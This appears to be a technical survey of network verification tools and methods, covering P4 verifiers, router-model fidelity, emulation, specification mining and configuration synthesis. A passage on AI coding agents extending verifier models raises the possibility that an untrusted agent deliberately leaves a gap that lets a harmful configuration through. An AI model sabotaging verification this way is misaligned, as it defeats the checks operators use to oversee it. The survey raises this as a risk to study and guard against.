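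Aquila, the verifier that Tian and colleagues built for Alibaba, puts the states in a fixed order and gives each a variable that records whether the packet has reached it. The formula then needs only 30 states. Tian and colleagues report that p4v, an earlier tool, ran out of memory on part of Alibaba's program and that another, Vera, ran out of time.

Switches can also keep values in registers between packets, so a property may depend on an unlimited sequence of packets. *P4K* (2018) proves that a small load balancer distributes packets correctly no matter how many arrive. The data-plane verifiers it considers could not prove this because each lacked support for either stored values or unlimited packet sequences.

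### Table entries that arrive at run time

A P4 program may be safe with some table entries and unsafe with others. Suppose a table has an action that reads the IPv6 header. If the control plane installs an entry that applies this action to an IPv4 packet, the switch reads a header that isn't there. A verifier that assumes any entry is possible will report a bug, even if the control plane would never install such an entry.

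*P4V* (Liu, Hallahan and colleagues, 2018) presents p4v, which lets programmers state their assumptions about the control plane. Slides by Foster (2020), one of p4v's designers, describe a test on `switch.p4`, which had 5,599 lines of code and 120 tables. Writing the assumptions took about two days and 758 lines, and p4v found ten bugs, including errors in the parser. But p4v does not check the assumptions, and *An Exhaustive Survey on P4 Programmable Data Plane Switches* (2021) criticises writing them by hand as cumbersome and error-prone.

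Vera uses symbolic execution, which follows the paths through a program with symbols in place of the header values and collects the conditions under which a packet takes each path. According to Tian and colleagues, Vera can check how the program handles a particular table entry but only partly supports arbitrary entries. A later tool, bf4, infers the annotations needed to prevent undefined behaviour such as reading a missing header. It can't infer requirements about what a particular service should do, which make up 90% of Alibaba's specifications.

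Aquila can check a program either with the entries currently installed or with any possible entries. If some possible entries would cause a violation, Alibaba's engineers can blocklist them so that the control plane can't install them later. This replaces an assumption about the control plane with a check on what it does, which matters if the control plane is not trustworthy. *How to Avoid Making a Billion-Dollar Mistake* (2019), which describes a safer version of P4, can prove more programs safe by assuming that the controller is well-intentioned, but a gatekeeper for an untrusted AI could not make that assumption. *P4R-Type* (2023) instead checks the programs that install entries, though it acknowledges that reachability also depends on the P4 program itself.

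Tian and colleagues report that Aquila found many bugs in its first half-year of use at Alibaba, and that no data-plane bug caused a failure after its adoption. This evidence covers only a short period and comes from the tool's developers. They also checked Aquila by translating P4 programs in a second way and testing whether the two translations were equivalent. This revealed errors in Aquila, including places where the developers had misunderstood the P4 language.

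Writing specifications is still a large part of the work. Aquila's specification language needs about a tenth as many lines as those of p4v and Vera. In *VeriLucid*, Sonchack, Zave and Rexford (2026) combine the program and its specification in one language, and claim a similar reduction over other tools that can express comparable properties.

### Compilers and hardware

A proof about a P4 program applies to its source code, but the switch runs the compiled code. A compiler error can therefore introduce a fault even when a verifier has correctly approved the program.

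*Gauntlet* (2020) describes a search for such errors in P4C, the shared open-source compiler, and in the parts that generate code for BMv2, a software switch, and Tofino, a high-speed switching chip. One of its techniques is translation validation, which checks whether a program is still equivalent to the original after a stage of compilation. The compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because each result is checked separately. In eight months, the researchers found 96 new bugs. The developers confirmed all of them and had fixed 54 by the time of the paper. The official P4 compiler project now runs Gauntlet automatically during development, though it can't handle every stage of compilation or every feature of the language.

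Even correctly compiled code can fail on a faulty chip. In *Meissa*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues therefore return to testing, which can detect faults both in the code and outside it. Meissa generates tests to cover every path through the program. Running a test on the real switch checks the compiler and the chip together, but even if one packet takes a path safely, others on the same path may still fail.

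## Whether the model matches the real router

A P4 verifier can read the program that a switch will run. The software in most conventional routers is the vendor's private property, so people who build a verifier have to work out from manuals, standards and experiments what each configuration command does. The function *F* is their reconstruction. Write *G(c, e)* for the data plane that the real routers produce from configuration *c* in environment *e*. Model fidelity is how closely *F* matches *G*. A mismatch can arise in several ways:

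| Failure | Example on the three-site network |
|---|---|
| Unsupported feature | R2 uses a protocol that the verifier has no rules for |
| Wrong semantics | the verifier ignores a command that changes R2's behaviour |
| Vendor bug | after a software update, R2 stops applying its ACL to some packets |
| Stale input | an engineer changed R2 by hand last night, and the verifier has yesterday's file |

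An unsupported feature does little harm if the verifier stops and reports it. Otherwise, all four can lead to a wrong verdict without warning.

### Proofs about the wrong network

A wrong model can hide a real fault. *Metha*, by Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, describes a network of many zones joined by a backbone. Zone 51 contains critical machines, and ACLs on the other zones' border routers should block all traffic to it. Somebody forgot the ACL on zone 10's border router. That router also has a leftover command to announce a very large block of addresses, which includes zone 51, if it knows a BGP route inside the block. When this command takes effect, the router adds a null route, which discards traffic for any address in the block that has no more specific route.

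The real router has no BGP route inside the block, so it adds no null route, and traffic from zone 10 reaches the critical machines. In Batfish's model, a route from another source activated the command, so the model added the null route and showed zone 51 as isolated.

The model could also report faults that did not exist. When an OSPF router summarises several blocks of addresses as one, it adds a null route to prevent loops. Batfish's model left this route out, so it could report a loop that would never occur. A false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time, but the false proof about zone 51 is worse because it leaves the machines exposed and gives the operator a reason to stop looking.

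### Undocumented behaviour

Most of the modelling errors that Brown and colleagues encountered with Batfish came from router behaviour that vendors had not documented. For example, an operator can configure a router to filter a BGP neighbour's announcements through a route map, a named list of rules, without defining a route map of that name. The router might accept all the announcements or reject them all, and the vendors don't document which. Real configurations contain many such oddities. Vendors' software updates can also cause errors, since a new version may process the same command differently, but Brown and colleagues rarely had this problem.

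Batfish's developers at first fixed these errors as they came up, but by 2019 they were looking for them in advance. Network engineers built small emulated networks, some with recommended configurations and some with deliberate deviations, and the developers checked Batfish's results against routes and test packets from these networks. They repeat these comparisons daily to catch errors that new code introduces. They also compare the BDD engine with a second engine that follows one packet at a time, which has exposed errors in features such as address translation. This comparison can't reveal mistakes in the forwarding tables, because both engines start from the same tables.

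Brown and colleagues say that users now seldom report modelling problems, and that Batfish can be useful without perfect fidelity. For example, it can warn an engineer that a route map is undefined without predicting how the router will handle it. This is a good argument for using Batfish to find mistakes. It is weaker when a verifier is used to approve changes, because a modelling error can invalidate a finding of no violations.

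There may also be few complaints because users don't notice the errors. Birkner and colleagues built Metha to search for such errors automatically. It generates configurations, runs them in the tool under test and on virtual routers with Cisco's or Juniper's own software, and compares the routing tables. Since trying every configuration is impossible, Metha uses only the lowest value, the highest value and one in between for each numerical setting. It then chooses tests that together cover every pair of settings. For four routers connected in a star, this took 1,794 tests. If the tables differ, Metha removes commands until it has the smallest set that still causes the difference.

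| Tool | Bugs found | Confirmed by its developers | Silent bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batfish | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| NV | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| C-BGP | 3 | none | 3 |

Metha found 62 bugs, and developers confirmed 59 of them. Of the 62, 52 were silent, meaning they produced a wrong result without a crash or an error message. Each bug required only one or two particular commands to trigger it, although many more were active in the tests.

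These numbers don't give the probability that a verdict about a real network is wrong, which depends on whether the network uses the affected commands. The results for Batfish also apply to a version from 2020. An operator would still have no measured value for ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ. Metha generates only consistent configurations, in which every route map that a router refers to exists, so it could not have found an error in how Batfish handles an undefined route map.

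### Differences between vendors

Routers from different vendors may behave differently even when they run the same protocol. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) analysed three years of incidents in the network of ByteDance, a large online service provider. There were on the order of 100 incidents, and network changes caused about a third of them. Vendor-specific behaviour played a part in 30% of the incidents caused by changes, or roughly ten.

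One of them involved the list of networks that each BGP route carries, which routers use to reject loops. ByteDance's engineers lengthened the list on one route by adding the number of their own wide-area network. Some vendors' routers check for loops only on routes from other networks, while others also check routes from routers in the same network. The router that relayed routes within the wide-area network did not make this extra check, so it passed the route on to the other routers, which came from a different vendor, made the check, and dropped the route. A verifier that applied one loop rule to all routers would mispredict how one vendor's routers behave.

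Another incident shows how a verifier's input can become stale. An operator disabled a group of BGP neighbours on a switch to move traffic away from it, then enabled the group again. On that vendor's switches, disabling a group also deletes the lines that assign neighbours to it, and enabling it again does not restore them. One neighbour therefore lost the group's routing policy, and all the traffic moved onto its link and congested it. A verifier using the configuration on file would have checked lines that the switch no longer contained. Changes made outside the normal process are also common in most networks, according to Brown and colleagues, which is one reason operators periodically run Batfish on the latest copies of their configurations.

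Google's engineers also report vendor bugs in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025), including a software version that chose internal BGP routes by the wrong metric. In another case, one vendor's router sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement that crashed the routing process on another vendor's router and caused a partial outage. A model based on the BGP standard would have missed both bugs.

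### Features that the models lack

To find out why so few operators use control-plane verification, Krentsel and colleagues surveyed 30 network engineers and interviewed ten others. Two-thirds of those surveyed had heard of network verification, but only 30% had tried to use it. Among those familiar with it, 74% named missing protocols or features as a barrier, the most common answer, and 52% named poor integration with existing tools. Two of the ten interviewees had tried Batfish in production, but none was using it.

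The sample is small. If 20 people were familiar with verification, 74% is about 15 of them. The researchers recruited participants through operators' online forums and then through those participants' contacts, so the engineers largely selected themselves and may not represent the profession. The survey is stronger evidence that missing features are a common complaint than it is of how many operators they deter.

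Google tried and failed to use Batfish on its global network between 2017 and 2021. In 2025, Krentsel and colleagues tested Batfish on 1,500 configurations from Google's production routers, and it could not parse any of them because they used unsupported features. Google's network is unusual, though, and Brown and colleagues ran Batfish successfully on 11 real networks, the largest with 2,735 devices. A parsing failure also doesn't give operators false assurance that a configuration is correct.

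Partial support for a configuration feature can be more misleading than no support. Krentsel and colleagues connected three Arista routers in a line, and Batfish reported that packets from the middle router could not reach the first, but Arista's own software delivered them. In the configuration file, the line that gave an interface its address came before the line that made it a routed interface. Batfish ignored the address because it accepted addresses only on interfaces already configured as routed.

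### Running the vendors' software

Emulation avoids much of this modelling by running the vendors' actual router software on ordinary servers. The operator loads the configurations and observes the resulting data plane. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes an emulator for Microsoft's large and varied network. According to Microsoft, its Azure engineers use the emulator to try out planned changes and failures.

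By itself, an emulator only allows testing. Krentsel and colleagues combine it with a data-plane verifier, an approach they call model-free verification:

1. The emulator starts the vendors' software for each router, connects the routers as in the real network, and supplies any outside BGP announcements.
2. Once the forwarding tables stop changing, the system copies them.
3. Batfish's verification engine checks the copied tables for every possible packet header.

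This replaces the hand-written model of the routing protocols, but the last step still relies on a model of how routers apply their tables. The result covers every header in *H* but only one environment in *E*. For a 30-router copy of part of Google's network, with millions of routes from each BGP neighbour, the emulator took 12–17 minutes to start, and routing then took about three minutes to settle. At three minutes per case, one emulated copy would need almost three years to cover all 500,501 cases of up to two failures among 1,000 links. More copies would shorten this, but Krentsel and colleagues accept that symbolic models are better suited to such searches.

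One emulation run may not show every possible outcome, even for the environment it tests. In a network like DISAGREE, it finds only one of the two stable states. The researchers suggest running the emulation several times, though they have not worked out how to explore the possible orders of announcements efficiently. Emulation can also miss some software bugs that appear only after a router has been running for a long time. It cannot detect hardware faults, such as one at Google that left a router's memory chips without the expected forwarding entries.

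Even with real software, the emulated network may differ from the production network. Gao and colleagues report that most emulators require users to manually adapt production configurations to the vendors' virtual routers, one of which has only ten ports. Each virtual router needs between 1 and 16 GB of memory, so emulating all of a very large network takes a lot of memory.

CrystalNet saves resources by emulating only part of the network, up to a boundary beyond which other devices should not affect the result. Gao and colleagues estimate that CrystalNet's method of choosing this boundary could have missed about 60% of ByteDance's change-related incidents. One reason is that the method assumes routers seldom rewrite the list of networks attached to a route, but ByteDance's routers often do. ByteDance instead emulates all its core devices, where more than 90% of these incidents occurred,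 and a sample of the others. Together, the emulated devices make up less than 2% of its network. This approach works only if the devices left out behave like those in the sample.

An operator can use emulation to check some of a model's results. For instance, a counterexample from Minesweeper is one packet in one environment, so the operator can recreate it in an emulator to see whether it is a false alarm. A single run can't confirm a proof, because a proof covers every environment.

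### A coding agent that extends the model

In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) keep the model so that proofs still cover every environment, but have an AI coding agent write its missing parts. They compare the model with an oracle, a trusted program, such as an emulator, that computes the routes a network settles on in one environment.

Let *N* be the model's formula for a stable state, as in Minesweeper. For each route *r* that the oracle reports, let *r*# be the model's variable for the same router and destination. The solver answers two queries about each test:

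| Query | Formula | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | *N* ∧ *e* ∧ (*r* = *r*# for every *r*) | a solution, because the model should allow the oracle's state |
| Completeness | *N* ∧ *e* ∧ (*r* ≠ *r*# for some *r*) | no solution, because the model should allow no other state |

In the three-site network with all links up, R1 sends traffic for the branch through R2. A model without OSPF's rule of choosing the lowest-cost path would allow R1 to use either R2 or the direct link. This model would pass the soundness query because the real route is one of those allowed, but it would fail the completeness query, which would find the direct link as a second solution. A model that required the highest-cost path would fail both queries.

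A self-contradictory model has no solutions, so it passes the completeness query, and only the soundness query detects the problem. Without the soundness query, the verifier could "prove" any property, as Minesweeper can for a network with no stable state.

If the model excludes the real state, the verifier can miss a violation and produce a false proof. If the model includes the real state along with some impossible ones, the verifier can raise false alarms, but a proof that a property holds in every modeled state is still valid. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a world model that includes too many possibilities to one that includes too few. The completeness query assumes that the network has only one stable state. It would treat the second stable state in DISAGREE as an error, so Protogeros and colleagues exclude such networks.

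When a query fails, the coding agent receives the test and the oracle's routes and edits the model. The system then reruns all the tests. Once they pass, a second agent reads the new code and writes tests designed to make it fail. The process ends when every test passes and the second agent has no more tests to propose.

The researchers started with a verifier of about 3,000 lines and asked a coding agent to add three features: OSPF areas, which divide a network into regions; BGP route reflection, in which some routers relay routes to others; and a form of virtual private network called L3VPN over EVPN. They ran each task once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with Claude Sonnet 5. All six runs ended with every test passing, with 544 to 648 tests per run, and each run cost about $19 to $42. A third model, Haiku 4.5, failed all three tasks.

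For route reflection, the agents at first followed the published standard. Under the standard, a router choosing between two otherwise equal routes first compares the identifiers of the routers that introduced them, then the number of router groups each route has passed through. FRRouting, an open-source router program, makes these comparisons in the opposite order. The difference matters only if the routes tie on every earlier criterion, so few tests would reveal it. The coding agents corrected the order only after the test-writing agent wrote tests with such ties.

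However, the oracle in this task was Batfish's model of FRRouting, not FRRouting itself. Batfish was also the oracle for OSPF areas, and only the private-network task used emulated routers. The results for two of the three features therefore show that an agent can reproduce another verifier's model, including any errors in it.

Passing the tests also does not prove that the model matches the router. Each test covers one configuration in one environment, but an operator wants to rely on the model in every configuration and environment. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that developers also validate hand-written models by testing, as Alibaba does by comparing its verifier, Hoyan, with its live network. They suggest altering parts of the model to measure how thorough the tests are. If altering a part changes no test result, the tests do not cover that part. This would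 reveal gaps in the tests but could not show that the model has no remaining errors.

Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA also expected AI to help write world models, and these experiments are a small trial of that idea. They tested for accidental errors, but an untrusted agent might deliberately leave a gap in the world model that lets a harmful configuration through. The operator would then depend on a test happening to cover that gap. Opus 4.8 wrote the tests in every run, and in half of the runs it had also written the code being tested.

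## Intent: saying what the network should do

Even with a perfect model of every router, a verifier can approve a harmful change if the specification does not express what the operator wants. Most networks have no formal specification. In *Improving Network Understanding*, Birkner (2021) gives this as one of the two main reasons few operators use verifiers, along with the accuracy of the models.

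Four terms are easy to confuse here:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | what the operator wants | outsiders can't reach the door controllers, and everything else at the branch works |
| Policy | one statement about traffic that a machine can check | isolation(R1, 10.3.9.0/24) |
| Specification | all the policies together | this isolation policy, plus a reachability policy for every other block at the branch |
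| Configuration | the text that tells the routers how to behave | `deny any -> 10.3.9.0/24` |

Engineers also call a router's rules for filtering and ranking BGP routes its "routing policy", but those rules are part of the configuration. A verifier compares the configuration with the specification, but no program can compare the specification with the intent, which exists only in people's heads. Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Config2Spec* that operators often do not know their own specification, because a network grows over many years and some of the engineers who built it have left. One operator told them that a plan to adopt a new monitoring tool had failed because the tool needed a specification.

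### One sentence with several meanings

Brown and colleagues give the example "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts". If reach(*a*, *b*) means that host *a* can reach host *b*, the sentence has at least four readings:

| Reading | In logic | Where it might be right |
|---|---|---|
| every host in A reaches every host in B | ∀*a* ∈ A, ∀*b* ∈ B: reach(*a*, *b*) | office computers and shared printers |
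| some host in A reaches every host in B | ∃*a* ∈ A, ∀*b* ∈ B: reach(*a*, *b*) | spare monitoring servers, one of which must see every router |
| every host in A reaches some host in B | ∀*a* ∈ A, ∃*b* ∈ B: reach(*a*, *b*) | users and a group of identical web servers |
| some host in A reaches some host in B | ∃*a* ∈ A, ∃*b* ∈ B: reach(*a*, *b*) | two sites that need at least one working connection |

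Suppose A contains *a₁* and *a₂*, B contains *b₁* and *b₂*, and the only connections are from *a₁* to *b₁* and from *a₂* to *b₂*. The first two readings are then false and the last two are true. The order of the symbols matters too. The formula ∃*b* ∈ B, ∀*a* ∈ A requires a single host in B that every host in A can reach. No such host exists here, so the formula is false even though the third reading is true.

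The operator must also decide whether "reach" refers to every packet or some packet, and to every path or some path. This makes 16 combinations, even without changing the order. For the load balancer with one blocked path, the requirement holds if "reach" means some path but fails if it means every path.

Batfish originally accepted properties as logical formulas. Brown and colleagues found it impractical to expect network engineers to write them, so they replaced the formulas with ready-made queries, which engineers fill in with endpoints, headers and paths. Engineers can still choose the wrong query, because they are used to tools such as traceroute that follow one packet at a time. They could instead write tests, which are much less ambiguous but cover only the packets they choose.

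### Uninteresting violations

Suppose the specification requires every packet from the head office to reach the staff machines at the branch. A verifier may report a violation even if the configuration is correct, because it checks every possible header, including those with a forged source address. The switch that connects the head office's machines may rightly drop such packets. Only 2¹⁶ of the 2³² possible source addresses, or one in 65,536, belong to the head office, so a solver that returns an arbitrary counterexample will probably return a packet with a forged source address.

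Brown and colleagues encountered this problem in real networks, along with two similar ones. Firewalls dropped packets from low-numbered source ports and packets marked as replies to connections that nobody had opened. An engineer testing by hand would rarely notice any of this, because ordinary machines rarely send such packets. A complete search reports all of these harmless violations, and a long list of them can hide a real fault.

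Some of these behaviours are device defaults that do not appear in the configuration, and others come from equipment that another team manages. Brown and colleagues therefore think it unreasonable to expect engineers to exclude every such case in advance, even if the specification is arguably at fault for saying "every packet". They found it more helpful to offer narrow queries with sensible defaults and to choose carefully which violations to show.

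A default that is sensible for one property may be dangerous for another. Ignoring forged addresses makes a reachability check more useful, but it could hide an attack in an isolation check, since an intruder might forge an address that the ACL permits.

### Mining the existing configuration

Config2Spec, the tool that Birkner and colleagues built, produces a specification from the configuration. For every router and block of addresses, it considers four kinds of policy: reachability, isolation, passing through a particular router, and balancing traffic over at least two paths. The operator also chooses the number of link failures, *k*, that the policies must survive. If Pol(*D*) is the set of policies that hold in data plane *D*, the mined specification is

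⋂ Pol(*F*(*c*, *X*)), over every set *X* of at most *k* failed links.

Config2Spec could compute all these data planes and keep the policies common to them, or it could give each candidate policy to a control-plane verifier. Either method alone is too slow for a large network, so it combines them:

1. It starts with the policies that hold when all the links are up.
2. It chooses a set of failures, uses Batfish to compute the data plane, and discards every candidate that does not hold there. It tends to choose links that many of the remaining candidates depend on.
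3. When this stops eliminating candidates quickly, it gives the rest to Minesweeper to prove or refute.

Sampling quickly removes policies that fail in most environments, and Minesweeper finds those that fail in only a few, which sampling could easily miss. On a topology with 158 routers and 189 links, up to three links can fail in more than 1.1 million ways. Birkner reports that Config2Spec needed about 114 samples on average to eliminate 90% of the candidates. The slowest cases on this topology took just under three hours with OSPF and 13.7 hours with BGP.

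The choice of *k* greatly affected the size of the result:

| Link failures allowed | Candidate policies | Policies in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| up to one | 93,416 | 17,908 |
| up to two | 85,021 | 703 |
| up to three | 98,838 | 7 |

These figures are averages over several artificial configurations. An operator could read seven policies, but they describe very little of a network of 158 routers. Nobody is likely to check 17,908 policies one by one.

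Mining finds what the configuration does, which may differ from what the operator intended. Take the three-site network with the mistyped ACL, which drops everything that R2 sends to the branch. With *k* = 0, Config2Spec would include

isolation(R1, 10.3.0.0/16)

in the specification. When an engineer corrects /16 to /24, the staff machines become reachable from the head office. A verifier using the mined specification would report this as a violation and block the correction.

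Mining can also leave out a policy that the operator wants. With the corrected ACL and *k* = 1, the unfiltered direct line violates isolation(R1, 10.3.9.0/24), so Config2Spec would omit that policy. A verifier checking the mined policies would then find no violation, even though the door controllers are still exposed. This also matters when researchers use mined policies to grade an AI's repairs.

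Mined policies are more useful as a description for an engineer to review. Operators told Birkner and colleagues that a specification would help them understand configurations full of forgotten emergency fixes. It would also let them check that the network's behaviour stays the same when they tidy up a configuration.

Anime, another tool, infers intents from the paths that traffic takes. According to Birkner, it looks for an intent that covers all the observed paths and as few others as possible. Suppose Anime observes traffic from two of a company's three European offices passing through a firewall. The intent "Traffic from European offices passes through the firewall" covers both observations but also applies to the third office. The operator may want this, or the third office may be a deliberate exception. Config2Spec avoids this risk by not generalising in this way, but its specifications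 are longer.

### Specifying only what should change

An operator changing a network usually knows what the change should do, even without a specification for the whole network. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a change to a large cloud provider's backbone that took engineers four attempts over three weeks. They wanted to move traffic travelling from region A to region D off the path A1–B1–B2–B3–D1 and onto A1–A2–A3–D1, without changing anything else. Each label stands for a group of routers.

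The first attempt had no effect on this traffic, because routers in region B announced the routes with a high preference, which BGP considers before path length. The second moved the traffic, but a typing error at B2 also diverted unrelated traffic. The engineers had to inspect 46 groups of changed paths, and they overlooked a second fault. An old mistake in the link costs was still sending the moved traffic through B3. They noticed this only after correcting the typing error in the third attempt, and the fourth attempt worked.

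The provider already had a verifier, which it used for general rules such as never blocking DNS (the system that translates names into addresses). To detect these errors, the engineers would have had to specify the correct path for each of about a million classes of traffic. Rela, Xu and colleagues' tool, instead compares the network before and after the change. Its specification for this change is roughly:

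```
pathShift := a1 .* d1 : any(a1 a2 a3 d1)
e2e       := a* : preserve ; pathShift ; d* : preserve
nochange  := .* : preserve
change    := e2e else nochange
```

The first line requires traffic between A1 and D1 to use some path through A2 and A3. The second keeps the rest of each affected path the same, and the last two lines require all other traffic to keep its old paths. If *Pre* and *Post* are the sets of paths before and after the change, and *Z* is the set of paths that a line concerns, `preserve` means

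*Pre* ∩ *Z* = *Post* ∩ *Z*.

Rela converts both sides to finite automata and checks whether they are equivalent, much as NetKAT verifiers do. When Xu and colleagues ran it on the second attempt, it found 15 violations of `e2e` and 24 of `nochange`, so it detected both faults at once. On the first attempt, Rela had also reported 17 harmless side effects, which the team then added to the specification as permitted changes.

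Writing the specification also revealed ambiguities. "Move the traffic to this path" may mean using all the possible routes through the listed groups of routers, or only some of those routes. Rela has a different command for each meaning.

Xu and colleagues also wrote specifications for every high-risk change that the provider's technical committee reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. They report only that there were tens of these changes. Rela could fully express the intended change to the data plane in 97% of cases, and 93% needed fewer than ten basic statements. Half needed only one, because forwarding was not supposed to change. Some of these changes did alter forwarding, in ways that could have caused an outage. Rela checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes, after about 140 minutes of simulation to compute the paths.

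The researchers wrote these specifications afterwards from the engineers' change requests, and ran them all on one recent snapshot because they did not have the original data planes. The results are good evidence that relational specifications are short and fast to check, but they don't measure how many errors Rela would have prevented.

For the three-site network, an engineer could correct the ACL using a relational specification that requires staff traffic to start reaching the branch and everything else to stay the same. Unlike the mined specification, it would allow the correction. But it would also preserve any existing faults outside the change, and a comparison made with all links up would not reveal the unfiltered direct line.

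Campion also compares two versions, but it compares configurations instead of paths. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* that it locates the components that differ between, for example, a router and its backup, or an old router and its replacement from another vendor. The operator only has to know that the two should behave alike. Campion can't find a mistake that is the same in both, because it only looks for differences.

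### Asking the user to choose

Requests to language models are often ambiguous. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) notes that even experienced operators typically leave something unspecified. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ambiguity would remain a problem even if the models made no mistakes.

Suppose R2 has the correct ACL, and an engineer asks a model to let a maintenance laptop, 10.1.5.5, reach the branch. The model writes a correct rule:

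```
permit 10.1.5.5 -> 10.3.0.0/16
```

The laptop can reach the door controllers if this rule goes above the one that protects them, but not if it goes below. Both positions are consistent with the request.

Mondal and colleagues' prototype, Clarify, has the model write the new rule separately from the existing list, along with a short formal specification of the rule. The user reads the specification, and Batfish checks that the rule satisfies it. Clarify then finds an input whose result depends on where the rule goes in the list, and the user chooses the right result. In this example, the user would see a packet from the laptop to a door controller and choose whether to permit or drop it. If the new rule overlapped with 100 existing ones, a binary search would find the right position after at most seven such choices.

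An earlier system, Lumi, asks operators to confirm its interpretation of their request. An operator could easily confirm "let the laptop reach the branch" without thinking of the door controllers, but would be less likely to overlook them if asked about one of them directly.

Mondal and colleagues also measured how often the order of rules might matter. In a large cloud network, 69 of 237 ACLs had overlapping rules, and 48 of these had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 ACLs had overlapping rules with different actions. The share fell to about 18.6% when they excluded pairs in which one rule covers everything the other does. Overlaps were much less common in the campus's routing policies, with only two among 169 route maps.

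Mondal and colleagues tested Clarify by building 14 route maps for three routers in an artificial network, which took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time. The prototype can only place a rule at the top or bottom of a route map, so it could not yet handle the ACL above, and they call the work a toy demonstration.

The method has two weaknesses that a larger test might expose. GPT-4 writes both the rule and its specification, so if it misunderstands the request in the same way twice, the rule will pass Batfish's check. The only safeguard is for the user to read the specification. The second weakness is that the questions can identify the right position in the list only if there is one. If the engineer wanted the laptop to reach one door controller but not the others, no position would be right, and a question about a single packet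 might not reveal this.

*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) instead investigates using the model's own uncertainty to locate the ambiguous part of a request.

### Finding what a specification leaves out

If large parts of a configuration have no effect on whether a specification holds, the specification is probably incomplete. Coverage tools look for such parts. One of them, NetCov, finds the configuration lines that a set of tests exercises. The simplest measure of coverage is the fraction of lines exercised.

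The corrected ACL on R2 has two lines. A test that the door controllers are unreachable exercises only the first, so its coverage is 50%. This suggests adding a test for traffic that should get through, such as a packet to 10.3.40.1. That test brings coverage to 100% and would also catch the /16 error.

Tests can cover every configuration line and still miss an error. With the /20 error, both tests would pass and exercise both lines. Coverage also counts only existing lines, so it cannot reveal that the direct link between R1 and R3 needs a filter that nobody has written.

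Localized subspecifications give more detail about each line. For a configuration *c* that satisfies specification φ, the subspecification ψ(*h*) describes every value *g* that could replace the value at location *h*:

*g* satisfies ψ(*h*) exactly when *c*[*h* ← *g*] satisfies φ.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a network must not announce private addresses in 10.0.0.0/16 to outsiders. An engineer writes a filter for 10.0.0.0/8, which blocks 256 times as many addresses, including legitimate routes. The configuration passes verification. The subspecification requires only that the filter cover 10.0.0.0/16, so the operator can see that the filter is broader than necessary and that the specification permits this. The operator may then decide to add a policy about the legitimate routes.

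Computing ψ(*h*) exactly would be very slow, because changing one line can alter routing throughout the network. Zhang and colleagues' tool, SpecLens, therefore looks only for values that preserve the current stable state. It uses Batfish to compute that state, assumes that each router's neighbours keep their routes, and replaces the value at *h* with a variable. An SMT solver then simplifies the conditions under which the router makes the same choices as before.

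Any single edit that satisfies the resulting subspecification is safe if the verifier's model is accurate. SpecLens may reject a harmless edit that leads to a different but acceptable state. Edits that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, if two lines accept the same route, an engineer can delete either one but not both. SpecLens therefore computes a joint condition for simultaneous edits.

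On Internet2's configuration, this took an average of ten minutes per block of addresses. Only 1.8% of the 89,586 locations were constrained when the specification required reachability to a single block. Many of the others would matter to other properties, but a location that remains unconstrained under the whole specification may indicate a missing policy or be redundant, like one of the two lines that accept the same route.

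Zhang and colleagues tested SpecLens with 15 professional network operators and eight graduate students. Each participant did four tasks, two with subspecifications and two without, and had to identify which of three proposed edits would preserve a given property. They could use any other tools, including AI assistants. With subspecifications, accuracy was 52% higher on average and the tasks took 23% less time.

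The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only on the two harder tasks, and the reduction in time was significant on only one of the four. Accuracy rose by 164% among students but only 39% among operators. Sixteen of the 23 participants said they would use the tool in their daily work, but its average usability score was 62, below the usual benchmark of 68. The researchers supplied the properties, so the study tested whether people could follow a specification, not whether subspecifications would help them notice a missing policy.

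## Configurations that are correct by construction

Once an operator has a specification, a program can use it to write a configuration as well as to check one. A verifier starts with a configuration *c* and looks for a violation of φ. A synthesiser starts with φ and looks for a *c* that satisfies it in every environment and for every header. The result is correct by construction if the method itself guarantees this. Other ways of producing configurations are easy to confuse with it:

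| Method | Starting point | Reason to trust the result |
|---|---|---|
| Template | a standard configuration with blanks, and a database of values | engineers tested some examples |
| Proposal and check | a configuration from any source | a verifier found no violation |
| Correct-by-construction synthesis | a specification and a topology | the algorithm produces only configurations that satisfy the specification |
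| Repair | a configuration that violates the specification | the tool derives the change from the specification, or checks it afterwards |

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that draft changes for other systems to check. These models belong in the second row.

Whether a generated configuration is correct depends on the specification, the model of the protocols, and the translation into each vendor's commands. Propane, a compiler that Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues (2016) present in *Don't Mind the Gap*, assumes that any other protocols in the network work properly and don't interfere with BGP, and that neighbouring networks implement BGP correctly. It produces vendor-neutral rules, which an adapter then converts into commands for a particular router. Propane comes with an adapter for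 Quagga, an open-source router program, and users can write others. A bug in an adapter could produce incorrect commands even when the compiler's rules are correct.

### Propane: compiling path preferences

Failures make BGP policies hard to write by hand. Beckett and colleagues describe a data centre with one group of public servers and one of private servers. A border router never announces to the internet the routes it receives from the private group's switches, which keeps the private addresses inside while all links are up. If its links to those switches fail, however, it receives routes to the same addresses from the public group's switches and announces them to the internet.

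In Propane, the operator instead specifies which paths traffic may take across the whole network, and in what order of preference. Suppose a provider has three routers, X, Y and Z, each with a link to the other two, and all three exchange routes by BGP. A customer connects to X and, over a more expensive link, to Y. Traffic for the customer should leave through X, and through Y only if no path through X is available:

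```
define Routing =
  { PCust => exit(X >> Y) & end(Cust) }
```

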